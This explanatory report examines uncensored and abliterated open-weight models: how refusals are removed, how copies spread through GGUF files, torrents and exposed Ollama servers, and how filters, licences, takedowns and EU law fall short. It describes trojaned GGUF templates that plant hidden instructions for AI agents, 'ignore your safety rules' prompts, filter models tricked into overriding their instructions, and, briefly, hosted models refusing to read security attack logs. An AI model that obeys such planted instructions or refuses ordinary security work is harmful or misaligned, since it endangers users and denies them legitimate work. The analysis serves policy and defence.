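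Hartford also objects to one company's values ending up in everyone's models. In Hartford's view, ChatGPT's answers had a liberal American slant, and models trained on them inherited it. Hartford wants Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each to have a model that suits them. The essay proposes "composable alignment", in which people start from a model with no values and add the ones they choose. Abliteration's policy tool is a commercial version of this idea, with the values kept in a filter.

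Perplexity's R1-1776 is probably the easiest case to defend on these grounds. In February 2025, Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of DeepSeek-R1 further trained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The name refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence. The company wanted accurate answers on political subjects and was not trying to make a model that would help with crime. The full model is large, so most people who tried it presumably used a hosted version.

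R1-1776 shows that a refusal can protect only a government, and that a developer can target one kind of refusal by training on the relevant subjects. Heretic targets refusals of every kind, so a model modified with it will discuss scam calls as readily as Tiananmen.

Weidmann thinks the main problem is that a handful of companies decide what is acceptable, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate". Weidmann also fears that the powerful will stay powerful forever if only they have unrestricted models, and is working to keep Heretic available in case sites like Hugging Face start removing abliterated models.

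This argument has some merit. OpenAI had a version of gpt-oss without refusals before it released the model to the public, and governments can make their own. But wide availability also gives these models to people who want to hurt others, and their victims have had no say in that, just as Weidmann had no say in OpenAI's rules.

Critics of Abliteration want elected governments to set the limits. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called it alarming that American companies were selling dangerous capabilities "without any regulation". Ejaaz Amahadeen, a technology investor, predicted a grey market in which companies would sell jailbroken versions of other developers' models. Venice and Abliteration suggest that such a market already exists, though it seems to be legal in the United States.

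Andrew Arditi, who led the 2024 research on the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about the models that came out of it. Uncensored models would exist without Arditi's discovery, since WizardLM-Uncensored and Dolphin both came before it. But the discovery made them much easier to produce, and most of the uncensored models people now upload are abliterated.

### What people do with the models

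A maker's reasons for releasing a model are poor evidence of how other people use it. Hartford wrote about novelists and free choice, but one GitHub user built a hacking assistant and a malware generator on his Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral. The user didn't need to modify the model further, and the criminal purpose came entirely from the instructions and software around it.

10a Labs looked at applications because they reveal more about how models are used than model pages do. It classed 411 of the 1,643 applications as openly malicious, meaning that their makers built them for hacking, fraud, malware or similar purposes. The other 1,232 could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. But these figures only count what programmers published, and even an openly malicious application may have no users.

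Private use on people's own computers is almost invisible, and the cases that surface tend to be reported by people who watch for trouble. The security company Alice, for instance, found a post on a cybercrime forum asking how to get an AI model to help with scam calls, and a reply recommending Heretic. A novelist using Heretic at home would have no reason to appear in such research. The known cases may therefore make criminal use look like a larger share than it is, though successful criminals also have every reason to keep quiet.

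## How modified models are copied, hosted and run offline

People who want to run an uncensored model at home often need a smaller file than the one its maker uploaded. Others make these smaller copies and post them on separate pages and sites, so one edited model can soon exist in many places.

### From an edited model to a laptop

Someone who edits a model typically uploads it at 16 bits per weight, split across several large files. Another person then converts it to a format that suits home computers, often GGUF, and usually quantizes it at the same time. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* attributes GGUF's popularity to the convenience of having everything needed to run the model in one file, and to quantized files being 50% to 75% smaller. Those reductions correspond to 8 and 4 bits per weight. According to Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, a GGUF file can also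 contain system instructions and a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the text the model processes.

The user opens the file in a runtime. Georgi Gerganov released one of the most influential runtimes, llama.cpp, in March 2023. He originally described it as a way to run a 4-bit model on a MacBook, "hacked in an evening" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*). LM Studio is a desktop program that also runs models. Ollama can download a model from its own online library and start it with a single command, and other programs on the computer can then send it prompts.

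The memory a model needs depends mainly on how many weights it has and how many bits each one takes:

8 billion × 16 bits ÷ 8 = 16 GB

8 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 4 GB

In practice, a 4-bit model needs somewhat more memory than four bits per weight. If the invented model Larkspur-8B stores a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for every group of 64 weights, that adds half a bit per weight, and the file grows to 4.5 GB. The runtime also keeps intermediate results in memory for text it has already processed. With 32 layers that each store 2,048 numbers per token, at two bytes per number, a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up about another 1 GB. The total of about 5.5 GB still fits on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

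*Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, the home page of the model-sharing site Pirate Face, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B at 56 GB and a GGUF copy at 12 GB. The copy uses about 3.6 bits per weight and, unlike the original, fits on a 24 GB gaming card.

Most people seem to accept the loss of precision. In *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS's survey of Ollama servers open to the internet, 4-bit formats made up 72% of model formats and 16-bit formats 19%. Rounding the weights this way is unlikely to restore refusals that someone has deliberately removed.

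### What a runtime checks

A runtime has to parse a file's structure before it can run the model, but it doesn't appear to check whether the model refuses any requests. The file format doesn't record this, so a runtime would have to send the model harmful requests and evaluate the answers. It would also need data on how the original model behaved.

Runtimes can miss ordinary malware too. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that researchers at Malspark examined all 3.27 million public model pages on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five with malicious GGUF files. The uploaders had advertised all five as uncensored or abliterated.

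Two of the files had a Windows trojan attached after the model data. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio don't read that part of the file, so the model ran normally. The chat template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a line of code that would unpack the trojan if the user ran it. In the other three files, the template added a hidden instruction for AI agents to download and run a script.

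Five pages out of 3.27 million is a tiny share, and most uncensored models are presumably free of malware. The five had 2,428 downloads in total, and nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected. But people who want an uncensored model usually can't get one from the original developer, so they have to trust someone they don't know.

The usual checks offer limited help. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, changes if anyone alters the file. Matching checksums show that two copies are identical, but not that either is safe. Hugging Face also scans uploads for viruses, but only files under 2 GB, according to Cornelißen, so the scan would skip even the 4-bit Larkspur. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, mentions that the company Protect AI runs a separate scan for malicious code and that users can see the results before downloading.

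The software that loads models can also be unsafe. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes a flaw in Ollama's GGUF file loader that let outsiders read an exposed server's memory, including other users' conversations. Ollama fixed the flaw in February 2026, more than two months before researchers disclosed it.

### Who makes the copies

10a Labs counted 8,164 compressed copies of 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, or about 2.4 per original. At least 1,011 accounts had uploaded them. Only 24% of the accounts that made originals also repackaged models, so a model can circulate in many copies even if its maker produced none of them.

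Three accounts made 52% of the copies: mradermacher (2,905), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364). RichardErkhov identifies with "Team mradermacher", so those two accounts, which together made 40% of the copies, may not be independent of each other.

The accounts work in different ways. Mradermacher takes requests from the public, in roughly 3,000 discussions so far, and has automated part of the work. Triangle104 chose models with words like "uncensored" in their names or descriptions. RichardErkhov has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, so the uncensored ones are a sideline. (10a Labs puts them at 6% of that account's output, but 364 out of 26,000 is 1.4%.)

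### Applications on GitHub

10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, to see how people use these models. It found 1,643 applications that run on an uncensored model, recommend one or select one by default. Ollama appears in the introductory notes of 43%, while 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. About 30% use models from Eric Hartford's Dolphin family, largely because Ollama's library offers them by default.

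General chatbots make up 37% of the applications, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs make up 16% each. Another 110 projects across several categories mention the messaging service Telegram. A Telegram bot lets people use an uncensored model without installing anything or knowing what a GGUF file is.

10a Labs classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious. The category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which is much broader. Even if all 257 cybersecurity tools and all nine malware generators were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 would be something else, so the 25% is not the share of hacking tools.

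As with the company's count of models, a single language model assigned the labels and no human checked them. Of the 44,705 candidates the search returned, 43,062 were left out. If the model wrongly rejected just 1% of those, the true total would be about 430 higher, an increase of a quarter. GitHub also returns at most 1,000 results per search, which probably led to an undercount of Chinese and Japanese projects.

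### Why applications multiplied before Heretic

Developers were publishing about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began to accelerate in mid-2025, several months before Heretic appeared.

Developers already had a suitable model in Dolphin, but they lacked an easy way to include it in their software. 10a Labs credits the growth to Ollama, which by then was a mature way to distribute models. A developer could tell users to install Ollama and run one command, instead of explaining how to choose, download and load the right file. Heretic users later uploaded hundreds of extra models each month, but an application needs only one suitable model, so these made little difference to developers who already had one.

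This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly timing. AI coding tools were also improving quickly in 2025 and could have increased the number of hobby projects of every kind. Separating the two causes would require comparing the growth of these applications with that of similar ones built on ordinary open-weight models, which 10a Labs did not do.

### What Hugging Face bans and removes

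Hugging Face has no blanket ban on uncensored models. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* reproduces parts of the company's rules, which prohibit content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that generates malicious code. Stokel-Walker points out that someone who removes a model's safeguards hasn't necessarily designed it for those purposes.

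The company can also moderate new kinds of content case by case, even outside the listed categories, according to ConductAtlas. Before uploading a model, users must take steps to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. An uploader who has removed every refusal would struggle to show they had done this. However, ConductAtlas labels this clause as one about Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone.

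Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* says that AI models are harder to moderate than static content because their risks need in-depth analysis. If the community flags a model as high-risk, the company considers options milder than deletion: making the model less prominent, asking the owner to make it private, or restricting who can download it.

In early October 2026, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name described it as abliterated "for offensive cyber". It left up another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same maker, which users can download only after accepting conditions. The maker says this model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Stokel-Walker asked the company why it had removed one model and not others, and got no answer.

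The maker's stated purpose could explain why those two models were treated differently, but not why a third GLM-5.3 derivative stayed up. Its page says it was "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers say they have tested it on writing ransomware. Perhaps someone reported one model and not the other. If removal depends on a model's name, uploaders can avoid it by choosing a blander name.

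GitHub also looks at how a project is configured and marketed when enforcing its ban on AI tools for purposes such as violent extremist propaganda. These are easier to judge for an application than for a model, because an application's instructions and code often show what its author built it to do.

何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits of models without safeguards outweigh the risks. Flick also stresses that makers lose control of a model once they release it. On that view, the important decision comes before the upload, and Hugging Face has no part in it.

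### Copies that outlast a takedown

Triangle104's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face some time after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed them or why, so this may not have been a takedown. It says copies of the account's 936 files persist elsewhere, but doesn't say how many copies exist.

By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five pages hosting the malicious files that Malspark found. Cornelißen found a file with the same checksum as one of them still available from Ollama's library, where it had 173 downloads. If a file known to be malicious can remain on a second site after the first has acted, an uncensored model that breaks no obvious rule is even more likely to remain.

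Pirate Face is a website set up to keep models permanently available. It offers Hugging Face models as torrents, which let people download pieces of a file from one another's computers instead of from a central server. The site advertises links that "can never be taken down" and says that more than 669,000 models are eligible. Its list of recent activity includes a model made with Heretic.

Pirate Face's own figures make its promise of permanence doubtful. A torrent works only while at least one seeder, a person with the complete file, is online. The site lists seven seeders for Qwen3.8-27B and one for the 765 GB DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. If that one seeder goes offline after Hugging Face removes the original, nobody else can download the complete file. The site also depends on Hugging Face for new material, because people can submit only models that are already hosted there.

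Torrents will probably preserve famous models well and obscure ones badly. But a dangerous model that a developer tried to recall would most likely be famous.

### Whether takedowns are futile

There is a strong case that removing a model is futile if the aim is to make it unavailable. People have already downloaded it, other sites may have it, and anyone who kept the 16-bit version can convert it again. 10a Labs concludes that removing an original does little to reduce availability, because the copies are on separate accounts.

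The same research shows that a few accounts do much of the repackaging, which could give hubs more influence. If Hugging Face removed every copy made by the top three accounts, it would delete 4,205 files, far more than the 192 originals it could remove by closing huihui-ai's account. But the originals would remain, along with 3,959 copies, an average of 1.1 per original. Popular models would still have many copies, and some obscure ones would have none.

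Having a large share doesn't make these accounts hard to replace. They have it because they are fast, automated and willing to take requests. If mradermacher vanished, some requests would go to other accounts, and many users could convert the files themselves. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly other accounts filled the gap when Triangle104 disappeared.

Evidence from image models suggests that takedowns can have some effect. In 2025, the hosting site Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, a reporter used a list of the deleted models to find that people had re-uploaded many of them to Hugging Face. The 5,000 models hosted there were at most a tenth of the number deleted. Others may have survived on private disks or less visible sites, but someone browsing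 the biggest hubs would have found far fewer than before.

Takedowns can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, but they may reduce the number of people who find and try a modified model. Removing models from Ollama's library may affect casual use more than removing them from Hugging Face, because so many applications depend on the library and the Dolphin models it supplies. Takedowns would also hinder legitimate users, including security researchers and novelists. They would hinder determined criminals least, because those criminals have the most reason to keep their own copies.

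Control over these sites and tools is also becoming more concentrated. The founding team of llama.cpp joined Hugging Face in February 2026. In September, Nvidia announced that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised to keep the site open to everyone (Yildirim, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'*). Nvidia will be able to change the rules of the largest hub, but llama.cpp is open-source, so others can keep developing their own versions.

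### Servers left open to the internet

Researchers can observe some private use when people leave their model servers open to the internet. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. If the owner changes a setting, or installs it in certain common ways, anyone online can use it without a password.

In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet almost every day for a year and found open servers at 152,137 addresses, but at only 16,059 on the last day, 13 February 2026. More than a quarter of the addresses appeared on a single day. SentinelLABS, working with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 over 293 days, of which about 23,000 formed a lasting core. The large totals accumulate over many months and may count one server several times as its address changes, so they are poor estimates of how many servers are open at once.

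*Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a newer scan by the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open servers on 10 November 2026. That is about half the number Xu and colleagues found on their last day, but differences in method could explain the gap. NewMaxx attributes a far higher estimate from May, 300,000, to the security company Cyera.

None of these figures is a count of uncensored models. SentinelLABS found at least 201 servers, about 0.1% of its total, with standard "uncensored" prompts that tell a model to ignore its safety rules. The models on those servers may have unmodified weights, and a server running an abliterated model without such a prompt would not be among the 201.

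A server's owner may not have chosen all the models listed on it. Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 54.8% of the open servers, and an outsider can add models as well as use them. Someone could therefore run an uncensored model on a stranger's machine, with the owner paying for the electricity.

The number of open servers is a poor guide to the popularity of local AI. Xu and colleagues found that the daily number fell by about a third between April and July 2025, around the time developers began publishing many more applications based on uncensored models.

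### What offline use hides

Someone who runs a model on a laptop with Ollama's default settings will not appear in any of these scans. Hugging Face may have recorded the download, but it can't tell whether or how often the person used the model, or whether they passed copies to others on a memory stick. GitHub and the model's developer receive no information either.

Researchers can't calculate what share of uncensored-model use is harmful, because they know neither the number of harmful uses nor the total. Surveys could give a rough idea of ordinary use, and police examinations of seized computers could reveal some criminal use. But people with something to hide may not answer a survey honestly, and seized computers come only from people the police have already found.

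## Safeguards shipped alongside the weights

Developers who publish weights often release other protections with them, such as a separate model that filters harmful requests or a licence that restricts how people use the model. Some also check who is downloading the weights or delay their release. These measures can protect people who use a model through someone else's service, but they do little to stop a person who runs the weights on their own computer. European law places almost no duties on someone who removes a model's refusals.

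### One request through a filter

A filter model labels text as acceptable or harmful. Most filters are language models fine-tuned to give a label instead of a reply. One example is WildGuard, which Young used to label refusals. The same model can grade answers in an experiment or block them in a product.

Suppose a company runs a writing assistant on Larkspur-8B, the invented model, with its recommended filter. A user asks for a story in which a retired burglar teaches the trade to a nephew. The company's software first sends the request to the filter, which returns "safe" because the company allows crime fiction. The software then passes the request to Larkspur.

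Larkspur writes a story containing exact instructions for defeating a particular lock. Before the user sees it, the software sends the request and the story together to the filter. This time the filter returns "unsafe", and the user gets a standard apology, even though Larkspur itself refused nothing. The filter would have worked the same way if Larkspur had lost its refusals during fine-tuning, so an honest company can use a filter to make up for such accidental damage.

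Filters also block harmless requests. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. If the filter catches 93.5% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it blocks 935 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. The company can make the filter less strict, but it will then miss more harmful requests. Hugging Face's security team was affected by this kind of error when hosted models refused to read its attack logs.

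### The main filter models

Meta released the first Llama Guard in December 2023, and other large developers of open-weight models have since published filters of their own.

| Filter | Developer | Parameters | What it returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | "Safe" or "unsafe", with the category of harm |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2, 9 or 27 billion | The probability that a text breaks a given rule |
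| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 or 120 billion | A label under a policy the deployer supplies, with reasoning |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | "Safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", with the category of harm |

All of these safeguard models leave some decisions to the deployer, whoever runs the model for users. ShieldGemma deployers choose the probability at which to block a text, and Qwen3Guard deployers decide how to handle texts labeled "controversial". OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard leaves the most to the deployer, who writes the whole policy. A gaming forum and a hospital could run the same files with completely different rules.

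OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* suggests using the filter when smaller classifiers handle a nuanced subject badly, when developers have too few examples to train their own classifier, and when a good explanation matters more than speed. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) advises against using either model as a chatbot. It also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, and that the models are slow and expensive to run on everything. In its own products, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look. It sometimes runs the slower check in the background and intervenes afterwards.

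### What the tests found

OpenAI tested its filters by giving them several policies at once and counting a text as correct only if every label was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger hosted model gpt-5-thinking and 32.5% for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b. These scores understate how often the filters judge a single policy correctly. A filter that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right on only about 47% of texts, if its errors were independent.

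On two older public test sets, both filters had F1 scores between 79% and 83%. F1 combines the share of harmful texts a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The smaller model did as well as the larger one on the first set and slightly better on the second, so a deployer may gain little from running the larger one.

More worryingly, OpenAI also found that its filter models were easier to trick than the gpt-oss models they came from. It tested whether a user's message could get the models to write "access granted" against their standing instructions. The larger filter resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%. OpenAI considers this less important in models meant for internal use. But a filter has to read whatever users write, including any instructions aimed at it, and someone who can get it to ignore its own instructions might also get it to label a harmful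 request as safe. The test used ordinary chat, so it doesn't show how often that would work.

In July 2026, Aliev and colleagues compared Llama Guard 4 with HyperSafe, their own method for restoring safety after fine-tuning. HyperSafe attaches a small network to the fine-tuned model, reads the model's internal activations, and responds with a refusal when a prompt looks harmful. It adds 3% to 4% to the model's parameter count, while Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, is larger than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the study.

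The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over the 12 fine-tuned versions where a model answered. HEx-PHI is a set of 330 harmful requests, and the BeaverTails set used here has 700 prompts in 14 categories.

| Test | Prompts Llama Guard 4 missed | Harmful answers, no filter | Harmful answers, HyperSafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 6.5% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 6.7% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
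| BeaverTails | 53.6% | 22.4% | 0.1% |

Aliev and colleagues compare the first column of figures with the last and conclude that HyperSafe does far better. They have an interest in that result, and the two columns seem to measure different things. Putting a filter in front of a model can't make it answer more harmful prompts. The unfiltered models gave harmful answers to 22.4% of the BeaverTails prompts on average, and to 41.7% at worst, so 53.6% can't be the rate of harmful answers with Llama Guard in place. It must be the share of prompts that the filter let through, many of which the model would have refused or answered harmlessly. Such refusals and harmless answers lower HyperSafe's figure but not Llama Guard's.

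If Llama Guard's misses were spread evenly over the prompts, it would cut harmful answers from 22.4% to about 12% on BeaverTails and from 23.3% to about 1.5% on AdvBench. HyperSafe would still be ahead, but by much less. HyperSafe also had an advantage on BeaverTails because the researchers had trained it on other prompts from the same collection. They acknowledge this and call the other two tests the fairer comparison.

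That training helps explain HyperSafe's score, but not why Llama Guard missed eight times as many prompts on BeaverTails as on AdvBench. The most likely reason is the difference in prompts. AdvBench consists of blunt instructions to do something plainly harmful. BeaverTails has two categories, controversial politics and unethical but legal behaviour, with no close counterpart in Llama Guard's list of hazards. If all 14 BeaverTails categories were equal in size, those two would account for only about 14% of the prompts, so Llama Guard must also have missed many prompts in categories it does cover. Some of these are probably mild questions that become harmful only with a harmful answer. A second check on the answer might catch those, but a count of missed prompts doesn't measure that.

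The difference matters a great deal for a model without refusals. Suppose Larkspur-8B-uncensored complies with 90% of harmful requests. With a filter that misses 6.5% of them, it would answer about 5.9%, not much more than the 4% that the original Larkspur answers without a filter. With a filter that misses 53.6%, it would answer about 48%. A filter can substitute for safety training against crude requests, but it misses more than half of borderline ones, so blocking those still depends largely on the model's own refusals.

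HyperSafe also slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Llama 3's average task score fell from 69.3% to 68.5%, but its scores on sorting news and on Dolly's general instructions each fell by more than 3 points. The comparison doesn't include how often Llama Guard blocked harmless requests, so it can't show which filter is better overall.

### Leaving the filter out

These scores apply only if the user runs the filter. Casper and colleagues consider filters very valuable to release with open weights, but call them trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. They therefore leave filters out of their list of technical problems specific to open-weight models. A GGUF file opened in a runtime contains only the model, so the user has no filter to disable. HyperSafe has the same weakness because its side network is a separate attachment.

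A filter protects users only if the deployer wants to protect them. It can stop a school's chatbot from giving a pupil instructions for self-harm, but it can't stop someone who downloads the chatbot's underlying model to get those instructions.

Most people never download a model and instead use one through a website or an app. A government can require the company behind that service to run a filter. This works better as models get larger, because fewer people can run them on their own hardware. GLM-5.3's main version needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, and KIberblick concludes that it is a model for hosting companies and firms with their own GPU clusters. A rule for hosting companies would reach most of GLM-5.3's users, including customers of businesses such as Abliteration that sell access to edited models.

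The European Union already has a roughly similar rule for sexual images. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, the ban covers both systems made for that purpose and systems that a company puts on the market "without reasonable safety measures" to prevent it. A filter is an obvious candidate for such a measure. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the ban applies to general-purpose AI providers as well as the makers of "nudifier" apps.

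This ban covers images, video and audio, so it doesn't require anyone to filter requests for malware. It applies to AI systems, and EU law treats a model on its own as a component of a system, so it is less clear how the ban would apply to someone who uploads only weights than how it applies to an app.

Requiring filters would not affect the smaller models. An uncensored 8-billion-parameter model runs on a laptop, and the people most determined to avoid a filter have the most reason to accept a weaker model. The requirement would mostly reduce casual misuse and accidents, which is still useful because those probably involve many more people.

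### Licences and gated downloads

A licence gives a developer a legal claim against anyone who breaks its terms, provided the developer can find the violator. This makes it more useful against established companies than against anonymous uploaders.

GLM-5.3's licence shows how few conditions a licence can impose. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written before the main model's weights came out, reported that Z.ai had not announced the licence terms. It noted that GLM-5.2 had used the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with software. Z.ai then released the main model's weights under a custom licence, which noze and KIberblick both describe as nearly identical to MIT, with one added condition. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash uses the standard MIT licence.

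The added condition applies to companies that sell access to the model, or fine-tuning of it, and give customers real control over inputs or settings. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion in any 12 consecutive months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Companies that only build the model into a finished product, or pass requests to another host, are exempt.

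This condition could improve safety at the largest cloud companies, which serve many customers but already have lawyers and reputations to protect. The licence expressly allows everyone to fine-tune the model and distribute altered versions, and neither account of it mentions a ban on removing refusals. Abliteration, the start-up that was selling an edited GLM-5.3 within days, would not need Z.ai's review unless its revenue passed $10 billion.

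A developer can also require people to accept conditions or prove who they are before they download the weights. This creates a record and discourages some people, but it doesn't control copies shared elsewhere. Meta gave the first LLaMA weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had shared them as a torrent.

Gating is especially weak when the licence is open. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a developer to verify users and still count as open-source, as long as the checks don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. But they also require an open-source licence to let recipients redistribute the model, so any verified user can legally upload it to a site that doesn't verify users.

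### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after announcing the model. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the safeguards needed more work first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* adds that Z.ai initially limited the most sensitive hacking functions to those partners and to verified users.

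Ordinary customers could already use the model through Z.ai's service, so for two weeks Z.ai had all the controls of a hosting company and could still cancel the release of the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release because it lets a developer learn from real use while it can still change its plans.

The delay could help by giving Z.ai time to improve the model's refusals and giving defenders a head start on fixing software. KIberblick says outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved. However, any improvements Z.ai made didn't make the refusals hard to remove. Anthropic's researchers later got around them at least 64% of the time with simple techniques in simulated tests, and every time by editing the weights.

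The head start is more promising because a repaired program stays repaired whatever happens to the model. Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, and says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. These totals cover several models, so they don't measure what partners found during the delay. Two weeks is also little time to find a flaw, write a fix and get users to install it.

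Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after release. Delaying release postpones that loss of control, and how much the delay helps depends on what people do with the time.

### Who counts as a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. If a company develops Larkspur and uploads it to Hugging Face, the company, not Hugging Face, is the provider. It is harder to determine when someone who modifies Larkspur becomes the provider of the new version.

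In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission answers that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. (Systemic risk means the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. The Act presumes it for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.) As an indication of a significant change, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original:

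C(modification) > C(original) / 3

If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

Removing refusals comes nowhere near this. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. If Larkspur-8B learned from 15 trillion tokens, that gives

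6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

and a threshold of 2.4 × 10²³. A good gaming card performs very roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second. Running Heretic on it for 45 minutes takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about a millionth of the threshold. The hobbyist would have to leave the card running for some 76 years to become a provider under this test.

Even Anthropic's edit of GLM-5.3, one of the most compute-intensive on record, falls well short of both fallback thresholds. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per GPU, close to the peak speed of a high-end chip, its 2,200 GPU-hours would total about 8 × 10²¹ operations, which is about a quarter of the lower threshold and 0.24% of the higher one.

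The European Commission intended the threshold to be high. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and that most fine-tuning won't qualify. A high threshold makes sense for the main purpose of sparing a small firm that adapts a model to Portuguese tax law from the paperwork of a major AI developer. Compute is also a reasonable rough measure of how much new ability a modification might add, but a very poor one of how much safety training it removes.

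The one-third test is only an indication, and the guidelines aren't binding. The Commission could argue that removing refusals from a highly capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, even if doing so took little computing power. An uploader could answer that the FAQ ties provider status specifically to the one-third figure. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act.

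Winning that argument might not achieve much. For an ordinary general-purpose model, a provider's duties are mainly to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, none of which requires the model to refuse anything. A modifier's duties cover only the modification, and a free, open-source release is exempt from most of the documentation. A hobbyist who abliterated Larkspur would have to produce little more than a copyright policy and a summary covering a few hundred prompts. Providers must assess and reduce the dangers only for models with systemic risk.

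For those models, the Commission's reasoning suggests that the original developer should be responsible. The Commission holds those who make large modifications responsible because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect systemic risk. Removing refusals is cheap, common and easy to foresee, so by the same logic a developer releasing such a model should include it in its own risk assessment, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that neglect their duties, although those whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

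Mayer Brown also describes 2026 Commission guidelines on general-purpose models, which it dates to 28 April in one place and 18 July in another. It reports the same 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models and mentions no change to the one-third test.

A modifier can also take on duties by changing a whole AI system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that someone whose modification results in a high-risk system may become its new provider. "High-risk" refers mainly to uses such as recruitment, policing and medical devices, so the rule would apply to a company that put an uncensored model into a hiring tool but not to a person who uploaded one for general chat. The EU has postponed these rules until December 2027 for most such uses and August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

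### The United States

American policy on open weights was still unsettled in August 2026, when Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open-source models as their abilities approached those of closed ones. An American version of the EU's compute test for modifiers would miss abliteration for the same reason. A rule for companies that sell access would be easier to enforce, because a company like Abliteration has a Palo Alto address and paying customers, while someone who uploads an uncensored model may be known only by a username.
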